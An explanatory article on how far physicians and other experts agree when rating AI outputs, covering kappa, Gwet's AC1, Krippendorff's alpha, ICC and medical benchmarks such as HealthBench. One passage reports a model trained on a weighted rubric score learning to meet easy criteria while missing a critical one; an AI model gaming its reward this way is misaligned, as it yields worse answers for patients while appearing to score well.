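# How far physicians, lawyers and programmers agree when they rate AI outputs

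## What does it mean for expert raters to agree, and how is agreement measured?

Expert rating means paying trained professionals to judge what an AI model writes in their own field. For example, a physician might rate a chatbot's advice on chest pain, a lawyer a clause that a model drafted, and a programmer a generated function. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use these ratings to evaluate their models and train them further. Two experts who read the same answer often rate it differently. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which their ratings match. Statisticians have several ways to compute it, which can give very different numbers for the same ratings.

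Demand for expert raters grew because automatic tests cannot check every kind of work. A model can learn to code by trial and error because a computer can run its programs to check them, but nothing comparable exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy. AI companies have responded by spending billions of dollars on professionals who write down in detail what counts as a job well done, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a San Francisco start-up that sells training data to these companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day. Recruiters offer a civil rights attorney up to $400 an hour and a software engineer up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. Programmers find such work too, presumably because running code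 shows little about whether a colleague could maintain it.

### From one verdict to a score

HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025 to test models' health advice, illustrates the first steps in measuring agreement. A physician reads a conversation, a model's response to it, and a rubric criterion, which is a statement that the response either meets or does not meet (that it tells the user to seek emergency care, for example). The physician then marks the criterion "met" or "not met". In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 such marks, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 cases. Each case is one combination of conversation, response and criterion, and at least half of the cases had marks from only two physicians.

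Physicians cannot read every answer from every new model, so developers leave most of the scoring to a model grader, a language model that marks the criteria in place of a human rater. Developers check the grader against physicians' verdicts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.709 on this check. Macro F1 combines precision and recall into one score for each verdict, "met" and "not met", and averages the two scores; a perfect result is 1. Once the developer accepts the grader, it marks the answers of the model under test. The benchmark score is usually a weighted sum, the points for the criteria an answer meets divided by the points available.

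The same arithmetic can be used to train a model. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The resulting score was the reward, which training tries to increase. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that a model trained on a weighted sum can learn to meet many easy criteria while missing a critical one. When judged by physicians' criteria that were not used in training, its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's. *ConRub-Med* (2026) drops the weights and counts all criteria equally. Even if physicians agreed on every mark, a poor formula for combining the marks would still make the score misleading.

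In an older method, the rater reads two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which learns to score the preferred answer above the rejected one, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI described this procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). If two raters would choose differently, the reward model learns from whichever of them the developer happened to ask.

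Ratings therefore come in at least three forms: met or not met, a choice between answers, and a grade on a scale, often 1 to 5. The form affects how often two raters would agree by chance. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) notes that choosing at random between two summaries would give 50% agreement; its labelers agreed with each other about 72% of the time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers and hired labelers agreed only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another, but they were picking the best of four texts, where random choice gives 25%. Allowing for chance, agreement was still lower in the 2019 paper, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

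### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of cases on which raters give the same verdict. With two raters this gives a single figure, but with three it depends on whether one counts cases or pairs of ratings. Suppose a panel of three rates each case as met or not met and splits on 30% of them. The panel is unanimous on 70% of cases. On each split, however, two raters still match, so one of the three pairs agrees, which brings agreement by pairs to 80%.

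The larger trouble with percent agreement is luck. Jacob Cohen pointed out, as McHugh recounts in a 2012 overview, that raters who merely guess will still match on some cases. His kappa removes the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own overall pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

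Suppose two raters judge 100 answers. Both pass 70, both fail 10, and they disagree on 20, with each rater failing 10 that the other passes. Percent agreement is 80%. Each rater has passed 80 answers and failed 20. If they rated at random at those rates, they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If the answers were more evenly divided between good and bad, so that both raters passed 40, both failed 40 and disagreed on 20 in the same way, percent agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would drop to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.6.

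When nearly all verdicts are the same, kappa can be low even though the raters rarely differ, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti, who described it in 1990, also found that kappa can rise when one rater is consistently stricter. In the lopsided example, if the same rater were stricter on all 20 splits, kappa would rise slightly, to 0.41, although a consistent difference in severity is not really an improvement.

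The paradox also occurs in real diagnoses. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), pairs of clinicians interviewed psychiatric patients to diagnose personality disorders. One pair agreed about whether 17 of 19 patients (89%) had antisocial personality disorder, but their kappa was 0.441. Another pair agreed about whether seven of eight patients had avoidant personality disorder, but their kappa was 0 because one clinician never gave that diagnosis. Lopsided verdicts are also normal when people rate AI outputs. HealthBench's physicians marked 77% of their verdicts "met", close to the 80% in the worked example.

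### Gwet's AC1, Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation

Kilem Gwet's AC1 keeps kappa's formula but estimates chance agreement differently. With two possible verdicts, chance agreement becomes 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of passes. Gwet reasons that raters guess only on the cases they find unclear, so a high pass rate should not count as evidence of guessing. In the lopsided example, q is 0.8, chance agreement is 0.32, and AC1 is (0.80 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.71. For the 19 psychiatric patients, AC1 was 0.870. A weighted version, AC2, handles ordered grades. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), on the rating of legal document recommendations, favours AC2 as the steadier measure when ratings are skewed.

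Kappa is sometimes the better measure of agreement on AI outputs even where one verdict is rare, although Wongpakaran and colleagues, who include Gwet himself, conclude that AC1 is superior in such cases. In the lopsided example, both raters failed only 10 of the 30 answers that either of them failed, compared with 40 of 60 in the balanced example. The lopsided pair is therefore worse at finding the same bad answers, as its lower kappa indicates, yet AC1 ranks it higher, at 0.71 against 0.60. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reads a low kappa in this way. Three model graders answered "false" to one question almost every time, so their percent agreement was high, but the low kappa showed that they did not agree on which answers deserved a "true". A developer who wants to know how often two experts will give the same verdict can use AC1 or plain percent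 agreement, but finding out whether they pick out the same failures requires kappa or, better still, the table of counts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the corrected figures because of this difficulty.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same case, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole pool regardless of case. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. For verdicts of met or not met, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For grades it can be the squared difference, so that a 2 against a 5 counts nine times as much as a 4 against a 5. Alpha accepts any number of raters and works when some ratings are missing, so it suits panels whose members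 each rate only part of the material. In the lopsided example, Dₒ is 0.20 and Dₑ is about 0.32, which gives an alpha of 0.38. This is almost the same as kappa, and alpha is just as sensitive to lopsided verdicts.

| | Both pass 70, both fail 10, split 20 | Both pass 40, both fail 40, split 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.38 | 0.60 |
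| Gwet's AC1 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Plain kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement. For 1–5 grades, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement. The other common choice for grades is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the rated items. An ICC is hard to interpret unless the author says which kind it is. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) lists four choices that determine the kind: whether the same raters scored every item, whether they represent a larger population of raters, whether the figure describes one rater or the mean of several, and whether it measures consistency or exact agreement.

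The last two can change the result greatly. If one rater grades four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another grades them 2, 3, 4 and 5, percent agreement is zero. The ICC for consistency is a perfect 1, because the second rater's grades are always one point higher, and the ICC for exact agreement is 0.77. Averaging raises a single-rater ICC of 0.5 to 0.75 for the mean of three such raters, though no individual rater has become more reliable.

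### When is agreement "low"?

Researchers have proposed several ways to interpret these numbers. In 1977, J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed calling kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect, though they acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary. On Cicchetti's clinical scale, values below 0.40 are poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and 0.75 or higher excellent. Klaus Krippendorff recommended relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.80, but allowed tentative conclusions from 0.67.

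Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, had two researchers sort 100 pupils' mistakes in mathematics tutoring into six categories. The researchers disagreed on 29 and had a kappa of 0.588.

| Scale | 0.375 | 0.588 |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | fair | moderate |
| Cicchetti | poor | fair |
| Krippendorff | inadequate | inadequate |

Cohn and colleagues had set a benchmark of 0.70 in advance and called their own figure "modest". Krippendorff set his limits for alpha, but alpha and kappa are usually close when two raters use plain categories. Geijer and colleagues warn that the same verbal labels don't apply to AC1, because it gives higher values than kappa on the same data when most ratings fall into one category.

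Percent agreement can mislead in the same way. In its 2022 paper, OpenAI called its labelers' 72.6% agreement "quite high". If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is about 0.45, which is moderate on Landis and Koch's scale and well below Krippendorff's threshold. Similarly, when Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify rubric criteria as factual, procedural or normative, the models agreed 80% of the time, but expected chance agreement was 65%, so kappa was only 0.43.

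A claim that experts show "low" agreement is incomplete unless it names the statistic, the verbal scale or threshold used to call it low, and the task, including the number of possible verdicts and how unevenly the ratings were spread across them. It should also give the margin of error. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) lists confidence intervals among good reporting practices. On the 100 tutoring cases, the best model's kappa against the human labels was 0.597, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.464 to 0.709. That interval covers parts of Landis and Koch's "moderate" and "substantial" ranges and includes Krippendorff's lower limit.

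### Agreement and correctness

None of these statistics measures whether the raters are right. Geijer and colleagues separate reliability, the consistency of a judgment, from validity, which requires an outside standard to compare the judgment with. Disagreement does limit how often raters can be right, at least where each case has one right verdict. If two raters disagree on 20 answers in 100, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 90%. But high agreement does not guarantee high accuracy, because both raters could be wrong on all of the other 80.

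Raters can agree for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the answer. They may have the same training or habits, or be following the same badly worded instruction. They may also use the same chatbot, in which case they will tend to agree with it and so with each other. Mercor requires time-tracking software partly because it has caught some contractors using AI to critique the AI, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. A narrower question also raises agreement. Raters who are told to ignore style and check only the facts will probably disagree less often, but their scores will then leave out the quality of the style.

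After Cohn and colleagues' two researchers had settled their 29 disagreements by discussion, three language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic classified the same 100 mistakes with the same codebook. The models agreed with one another at kappas of 0.755 to 0.781, but with the human labels at only 0.524 to 0.597. The models all attributed mistakes too readily to a gap in the pupil's understanding of a concept. Judged by agreement alone, they would have seemed more reliable than the two researchers, whose independent labels had matched at 0.588 before the discussion. The paper acknowledges that the human labels may also be wrong, given how often the researchers first disagreed.

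The 2019 paper on human preferences called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of people whose judgments had trained it. A good result shows that the model has learned to satisfy those people, but it doesn't show whether their judgments were the right ones to learn.

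## How often do physicians agree about a model's medical answers?

Physicians agreed on 67% to 95% of medical answers, depending on the task, in a collection of scores called GRAND-ROUNDS. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) assembled the collection mostly from seven earlier studies. It contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to 5,250 responses. Nine AI models wrote some of the responses and 160 clinicians wrote the others, so the agreement figures do not describe AI outputs alone.

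The physicians agreed most often about management decisions, such as whether to drain fluid from the abdomen of a patient with cirrhosis. They agreed on 95% of those cases, 92% of responses to difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 88% of responses to emergency cases from a Boston hospital. Agreement fell to 77% for the reasoning in written consultation notes. It was lowest, at 67%, for another set of diagnostic cases, which physicians scored on a 19-point rubric.

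These tasks call for different amounts of judgment. On the journal and emergency cases, the physician checks whether the correct diagnosis is among those the response proposes, and gives up to 5 points. With the management rubrics, the physician gives points for particular decisions in each case. For the consultation notes, the physician judges how well the writer explained the leading diagnosis and the alternatives. The 19-point rubric has points for candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps, so two physicians have many chances to differ.

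### How the margin changes the result

Buckley and colleagues counted scores up to one point apart as agreement on the two 5-point tasks. Two physicians therefore agree by this measure even if one gives a 5 because the correct diagnosis is on the list and the other gives a 4 because they see only a close diagnosis there. On the other tasks, the margin was 10% of the maximum score, which is one point for the consultation notes and 1.9 points for the 19-point rubric. For management, the researchers added up the scores on all of a case's questions before comparing them, so two physicians could disagree on individual questions and still have the same total.

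Weighted kappa nearly reverses the order of the tasks. It is 0.92 on the 19-point rubric, where percent agreement was lowest, 0.90 on management and 0.83 on the consultation notes, but only 0.68 on the journal cases and 0.66 on the emergency cases. Buckley and colleagues used the quadratic version, in which a disagreement counts by the square of its size:

κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between the two scores) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

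The squared difference expected by chance grows with the spread of the scores. Suppose two physicians always differ by 2 points on the 19-point rubric, equally often in each direction, and each one's scores have a standard deviation of 5. Their percent agreement is zero because their scores are never within 1.9 points of each other. But their squared difference is always 4, and the value expected by chance is 50 (twice the variance of 25), so kappa is 1 − 4/50 = 0.92. If two other physicians each toss a coin to decide whether to give a list of diagnoses a 4 or a 5, their scores are always within one point, so their percent agreement is 100%, but their kappa is about 0.

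The real scores were less extreme, but the physicians' average on the journal cases was still 88% of the maximum. That left little room for scores to vary, so the 92% agreement is weaker evidence of shared judgment than it looks. On the 19-point rubric, physicians seem to have agreed fairly well about which responses were stronger, while often differing by a few points on the score. That may be good enough for ranking models, but it is a problem for a developer who wants to set a pass mark. Each of the earlier studies also had its own panel, so some of the differences between tasks may be due to differences between graders.

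Almost any set of ratings can look consistent if agreement is defined loosely enough. In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked three cancer specialists to rate answers to 25 questions from patients and their relatives. The answers came from three language models and a group of licensed social workers. The researchers divided them into 648 paragraphs of advice, and the specialists graded each one from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it. In over 80% of paragraphs, the highest and lowest of the three grades were no more than two points apart. Zhu and colleagues say this suggests "high agreement".

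Two points is half the length of the scale. In one of the paper's examples, a paragraph that suggested fentanyl, a powerful opioid, for a cancer patient's pain received a 3 and the label "Bad or inappropriate advice". A 5 from another specialist would have been within the margin, so the panel could count as agreeing even if one member thought the advice inappropriate and another gave it full marks.

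Specialists grading at random would often meet this standard too. If three specialists each picked one of the five grades with equal probability, their grades would be within two points of each other in 65 of the 125 possible combinations (52%). Chance agreement is higher when grades cluster near the top of the scale, as they did here, with an average of about 3.7 across the four sources of answers. If the specialists had drawn their grades at random from a pool with the same average (30% fives, 30% fours, 25% threes, 10% twos and 5% ones), they would have been within two points on 74% of paragraphs. If the observed figure were exactly 80%, correcting it for chance as kappa does would give only about 0.2.

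The pool is hypothetical, so 0.2 does not estimate the specialists' actual agreement. They probably agreed more than they would have by guessing, because their grades most often differed by one point, whereas blind draws from this pool would most often differ by two. A weighted kappa or an ICC would have measured how much more. Up to 129 paragraphs may have failed even this lenient test, with grades as far apart as 2 and 5.

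### Correct or incorrect

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five language models fill in flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Each card had one gap. Ten physicians then marked the answers to the same 200 questions as correct or incorrect, with no grade in between, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. They worked independently, using a reference answer and written guidelines with examples. If the question is which vitamin matters for blood clotting, for instance, "vitamin K" and its chemical name are both correct, while "fat-soluble vitamins" is too general.

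On average, two physicians gave the same verdict on 84.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.612. They differed on about one answer in six, even though a missing word or phrase should be easier to check than most medical outputs. One likely reason is that they disagreed about how specific an answer must be. The questions chosen made this more likely, because in 80% of them no model had reproduced the reference answer word for word. Disagreement was about as common on a further 3,600 questions, where 2,770 of the 18,000 answers (15%) had no majority verdict after the first two physicians rated them.

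Percent agreement was highest where the models did worst. Physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. But only 13.6% of the small model's answers were correct, and raters agree more often by chance when most answers get the same verdict. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was slightly lower for the small model, at 0.618 against 0.656.

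The figures also leave out some of the hardest answers. Philipp and colleagues dropped a pair of ratings whenever either physician abstained, and physicians abstained more as the questions got harder. The median abstention rate was 2.7% for the easiest group of questions and 13.7% for the hardest. If a developer needed a verdict on every answer, these physicians would have to guess instead of abstaining, and they would probably agree less when they did.

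The same ten physicians agreed much less about whether each question was easy, medium or hard (alpha 0.208) than about correctness (0.598). The guidelines explained at length what made an answer correct, but told the physicians to rate difficulty by their own impression. Their backgrounds may also have contributed to the disagreement. Eight of the ten worked in neurology departments and one in paediatrics, while the flashcards covered medicine broadly, and a question that a neurologist finds easy may be hard for a paediatrician. Philipp and colleagues claim only that the difficulty ratings record the panel's impressions.

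Physicians agree about as much on whether a text contains a given fact as they do on correctness. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), seven physicians judged whether AI-written clinical summaries contained certain key facts. The kappa for a single physician was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.83).

Completeness seems to be harder to agree on than accuracy. A senior ophthalmologist and a resident, a doctor still in specialist training, rated 640 answers to questions about the eyes for *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*. Their kappa was 0.664 for accuracy and 0.650 for empathy, but 0.572 for completeness. Physicians can check accuracy against medical knowledge that they share, whereas completeness depends on what each of them thinks the patient needs to know. The ophthalmologist also gave lower average scores on all three qualities, so part of the disagreement was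 simply a difference in strictness. (Empathy may be harder to judge in psychiatric care, where a reply's tone can matter as much as its content.)

### Judging the whole output

Agreement was lower again when clinicians scored longer outputs for general qualities. In *MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on a wide range of medical tasks and compared automated scores with clinicians' ratings of 31 clinical notes and 25 answers to patients' questions. According to the version in *Nature Medicine*, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), 20 practising clinicians rated these 56 outputs for accuracy, completeness and clarity.

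The average ICC between clinicians was 0.43, which is "fair" on Cicchetti's scale, but this overstates how well they agreed. Bedi and colleagues first rescaled each clinician's scores to the same average and spread, so a clinician who was always stricter than the others would not have lowered the result. Their ICC also describes the reliability of two clinicians' scores averaged together. For one clinician, the equivalent is roughly 0.43 / (2 − 0.43) = 0.27, which is "poor" on the same scale.

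The low ICC may partly reflect how similar the outputs were in quality. Even careful clinicians would get a low ICC if most of the outputs were about equally good. The sample was also small. The 95% interval for the overall ICC runs from 0.295 to 0.585, and for the clinical notes alone it runs from 0.201 to 0.945, which is compatible with anything from poor to near-perfect agreement.

Bedi and colleagues use the clinicians' 0.43 as a benchmark for a jury of three language models, whose combined scores had an ICC of 0.47 with the clinicians' ratings. They call this "good agreement" and conclude that the jury can replace clinicians. But the interval around 0.47, from 0.10 to 0.69, is too wide to show that the jury agreed with the clinicians more than they agreed with each other. The comparison also favours the jury, because averaging three models' scores removes some of their individual quirks,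 while the clinicians' figure comes from comparing them in pairs.

The German study shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The physicians' average kappa was 0.612 with one another, but 0.709 when Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority verdict of the other nine. The best model grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the panel's majority. That is higher than the first figure but slightly lower than the second, which is the fair comparison. In GRAND-ROUNDS, the model's agreement with the physicians is also not directly comparable with their agreement with one another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the physicians' scores on 82% of the consultation notes, while the physicians agreed with one another on only 77%. But where a note had several scores, Buckley and colleagues compared the model with the score the physicians had settled on or,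 if there was none, with their average. Both are easier to match than one physician's first opinion.

| Study and task | Raters | Scale | Percent agreement | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckley and colleagues, management | 11 physicians across all five tasks | points set for each case | 95% (within 10%) | weighted κ 0.90 |
| Buckley and colleagues, journal cases | as above | 0–5 | 92% (within 1 point) | weighted κ 0.68 |
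| Buckley and colleagues, emergency cases | as above | 0–5 | 88% (within 1 point) | weighted κ 0.66 |
| Buckley and colleagues, consultation notes | as above | 0–10 | 77% (within 10%) | weighted κ 0.83 |
| Buckley and colleagues, diagnostic reasoning | as above | 0–19 | 67% (within 10%) | weighted κ 0.92 |
| Philipp and colleagues, correctness | 10 physicians | correct or incorrect | 84% (exact) | κ 0.61 |
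| Philipp and colleagues, question difficulty | 10 physicians | easy, medium or hard | not reported | α 0.21 |
| *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, facts in summaries | 7 physicians | present or absent | not reported | κ 0.67 |
| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, accuracy | ophthalmologist and resident | graded | 84% | κ 0.66 |
| *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, completeness | ophthalmologist and resident | graded | 80% | κ 0.57 |
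| Bedi and colleagues, notes and patient answers | 20 clinicians | accuracy, completeness and clarity | not reported | ICC 0.43 |
| Zhu and colleagues, cancer advice | 3 cancer specialists | 1–5 | over 80% (within 2 points) | not reported |

The agreement figures tend to be higher where physicians had a reference answer or a detailed rubric than where they had to rely on their own sense of what was complete, clear or difficult. The rows can't be ranked directly against each other, because the margins, statistics and materials all differ.

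### Replacing grades with yes-or-no questions

Google researchers tried to raise agreement by changing the questions raters answer. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes an experiment on answers about metabolic health, which includes diabetes, heart disease and obesity. The researchers split each criterion that raters would normally grade on a scale into several narrower yes-or-no questions. They reasoned that deciding whether something is in the answer leaves less room for interpretation than choosing between a 3 and a 4.

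This produced far more questions than human raters could reasonably get through, so the team kept only those relevant to each answer. In one version, three medical experts voted on which questions were relevant, and the majority decided. In another, Google's Gemini model selected the questions, and its choices matched the experts' votes about 77% of the time.

Raters agreed significantly more on the yes-or-no questions than on the graded scales, as measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). This advantage remained when the list was cut to the relevant questions, even when Gemini selected them. Rating with the shorter list took less than half as long as with the full list, and about half as long as with the graded scales. Both experts and non-experts saved time.

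Some of the gain in agreement may come from adding up 30 answers. A rater's careless mistakes partly cancel in the total, as they do when several raters' scores are averaged. The total can therefore be more reliable than a single grade even if none of the 30 questions is clearer than the old scale. This is still an improvement for a developer who uses only the total.

It is less clear that physicians who use a checklist agree more about quality. Two physicians rating a reply to a man with diabetes and chest pain might both confirm that it mentions his blood sugar, asks about his medication and tells him to see a doctor. One might still think the reply is good, while the other thinks it is dangerously calm because it does not tell him to call an ambulance. Their ratings will show this disagreement only if the checklist has a question about urgency; otherwise, they will appear to agree completely.

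Yes-or-no questions therefore shift much of the judgment from the rater to whoever writes and selects the questions. In the Google team's method, three experts decided by majority vote which questions were relevant. When physicians give grades, much of their disagreement is about whether a detail matters to a particular patient, and the vote settled that before the rating began. Metwally and McDuff accept that the finer distinctions of a graded scale can sometimes be useful.

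The researchers also tested whether the new scores respond to the quality of an answer. A model answered health questions for 141 people with metabolic conditions, once with the person's full health data and once without the key measurements, and an automated grader scored both versions. The grader consistently scored the version without the measurements lower when it used yes-or-no questions, but the difference was smaller and less regular when it used graded scales. This is good evidence that the yes-or-no scores track the use of personal data. But the researchers had removed that data from one version and told the model not to use any, so the test cannot show whether physicians would agree on which of two equally well-informed answers gives better advice.

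In GRAND-ROUNDS, the physicians' weighted kappa on the management questions was 0.90, which suggests that the rubrics were clear. Buckley and colleagues then gave OpenAI's GPT-5 only the opening words of each case and scored its answers with PrecepTron, a model grader that they had trained on physicians' scores. On four of the five questions they tested, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available points when given 50 tokens (about 40 words) or fewer. The researchers note that the questions themselves may have given away important details, but they also suspect that the rubrics reward good guesses, in which case the scores would be a weak measure of clinical reasoning even though physicians agreed closely on them.

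Detailed rubrics do not guarantee agreement on the score. When Buckley and colleagues had three leading models grade the same responses with the 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro awarded 74% of the points on average, the same as the physicians, while GPT-5 awarded 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 awarded 57%. All the graders had the same written criteria, so the gap must come from how they applied them, such as how much evidence they required before giving the point for a diagnosis. Physicians may share some of these unwritten standards through their training, but not all of them, because HealthBench's physicians only have to mark each criterion as met or not met and still disagree on some.

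## What explains the splits in a large physician panel?

HealthBench's physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases and split on 22.5%. Their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was about 0.36. Borgohain and Mariathas tested whether the splits came from strict physicians, vague criteria, contentious specialties or incomplete conversations, and found that only incomplete conversations made much difference.

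### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The terms level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise come from *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. Level noise is a difference in average strictness, as when one physician marks fewer criteria as met than her colleagues across all cases. Pattern noise is variation in how physicians react to particular cases. Two physicians may be equally strict overall, but one is harder on answers that omit drug interactions and the other on answers that sound alarming. Occasion noise comes from passing circumstances such as tiredness or haste, so the same physician might give the same answer a different mark the next day.

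Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, give the example of two men who visit a cardiology clinic because of chest pain at work. One is told he has strained a muscle, while the other is referred for an angiogram, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. If they saw different doctors, the second man's doctor may refer more patients in general (level noise). If they saw the same doctor, the doctor may always refer farmers because he once missed a serious diagnosis in one (pattern noise), or he may have been running late when he saw the second man (occasion noise).

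A developer can correct level noise by adjusting each physician's scores for strictness. Asking the same physician again on another day would average out some occasion noise but not the physician's habits, which only the opinions of other physicians can balance.

### Dividing up the variance

To find out how much of the variation came from physicians and how much from criteria, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a linear mixed model. They coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and treated each mark as a sum:

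mark = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

The physician effect is how far a physician's marks tend to lie above or below the average, and the criterion effect is the same measure for a criterion. The residual is what is left of a mark after subtracting the other terms. The model estimates how much each term varies.

| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
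| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician component measures level noise. Its square root is about 0.066, so physicians' pass rates typically lie within 6 or 7 percentage points of the average. In this model, the chance that two physicians disagree on a case is twice the variance between marks of the same case. Making all physicians equally strict would therefore lower the split rate by only 2 × 0.0043, or about 0.9 percentage points, from 22.5% to 21.6%. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the marks of seven outlying physicians, the rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

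The criterion component is larger, but most of it probably reflects differences in difficulty rather than disagreement, because a criterion that is hard to meet lowers both physicians' marks on a case. When the researchers analyzed disagreement directly, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance, depending on the measure. Knowing the criterion therefore does little to predict whether two physicians will agree.

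The wording of criteria may still matter often in the rest of HealthBench. The analysis covers only 34 criteria, which physicians had already selected by consensus, and some of the others are much worse. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and found one criterion that read, in full, "Uses heavily technical terms like." Another rubric took points away for advice that it also rewarded. Physicians are unlikely to mark such criteria consistently.

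### What the residual contains

The 81.8% is the residual, the variation the model leaves unexplained, and it includes variation that isn't disagreement. It therefore doesn't measure the share of disagreement that comes from hard medical questions. The model has no term for the case, so differences between answers go into the residual even when physicians agree. For example, one answer might tell a patient to call an ambulance and another might not. If all physicians mark the first as met and the second as not met, that difference still adds to the residual, so a panel that agreed perfectly could have a large one.

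The split rate gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With two physicians per case, the variance between marks of the same case is half the split rate, or about 0.113. The total variance for a 77% pass rate is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.177. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 64% of the variance, and the other 36% comes from differences between cases that physicians agree on. The criterion component can explain at most 15.8 of those 36 percentage points. The remaining 20 or so must be in the residual, so shared judgments about which answers are better make up at least a quarter of it.

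Borgohain and Mariathas treat the whole residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise, which overstates both. They also compare the residual with the results of 6,342 medical students, where about 80% of the error variance was at the level of the individual question. The similarity between the two percentages is weak evidence of a common cause because part of the HealthBench figure is not error.

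The rest of the residual contains physicians' stable habits, momentary lapses, misreadings of the criterion and, presumably, some real medical ambiguity, which the model cannot separate. The boundary between residual and criterion is also inexact. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that a fully crossed model, which treats physicians and criteria as independent sources of variation, would have been more appropriate but was hard to compute on so much data. Some of the 15.8% may therefore reflect differences in how individual physicians read a criterion.

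### Tests that found little

If medical ambiguity were concentrated in certain fields, physicians would split much more often in some specialties than in others. The researchers had a language model assign the conversations to 26 specialties. Physicians split on 20.8% of cases in family medicine, 24.1% in emergency medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology. Vascular surgery had the highest rate, 31.8%, but only 44 cases. Overall, split rates varied across specialties more than chance would predict, but no two specialties differed significantly after correction for the 300 pairwise comparisons.

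Physicians also didn't agree noticeably more when they worked within their own specialty. This was a weak test, because the data do not record each physician's specialty. Borgohain and Mariathas inferred it from the kind of case each physician had rated most often, which made up, on average, only 42% of that physician's cases. With so many wrong guesses, the test could easily miss a real benefit of expertise.

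HealthBench labels its material by theme, category within the theme, and the quality each criterion measures, such as accuracy or completeness. Adding these labels to the statistical model reduced the residual variance by only 0.12%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The labels mostly explained differences between criteria that the statistical model had already captured. Split rates still varied somewhat across seven groups of cases, from 19.2% for how cautiously the answer was worded to 30.0% for whether the AI had asked for more context.

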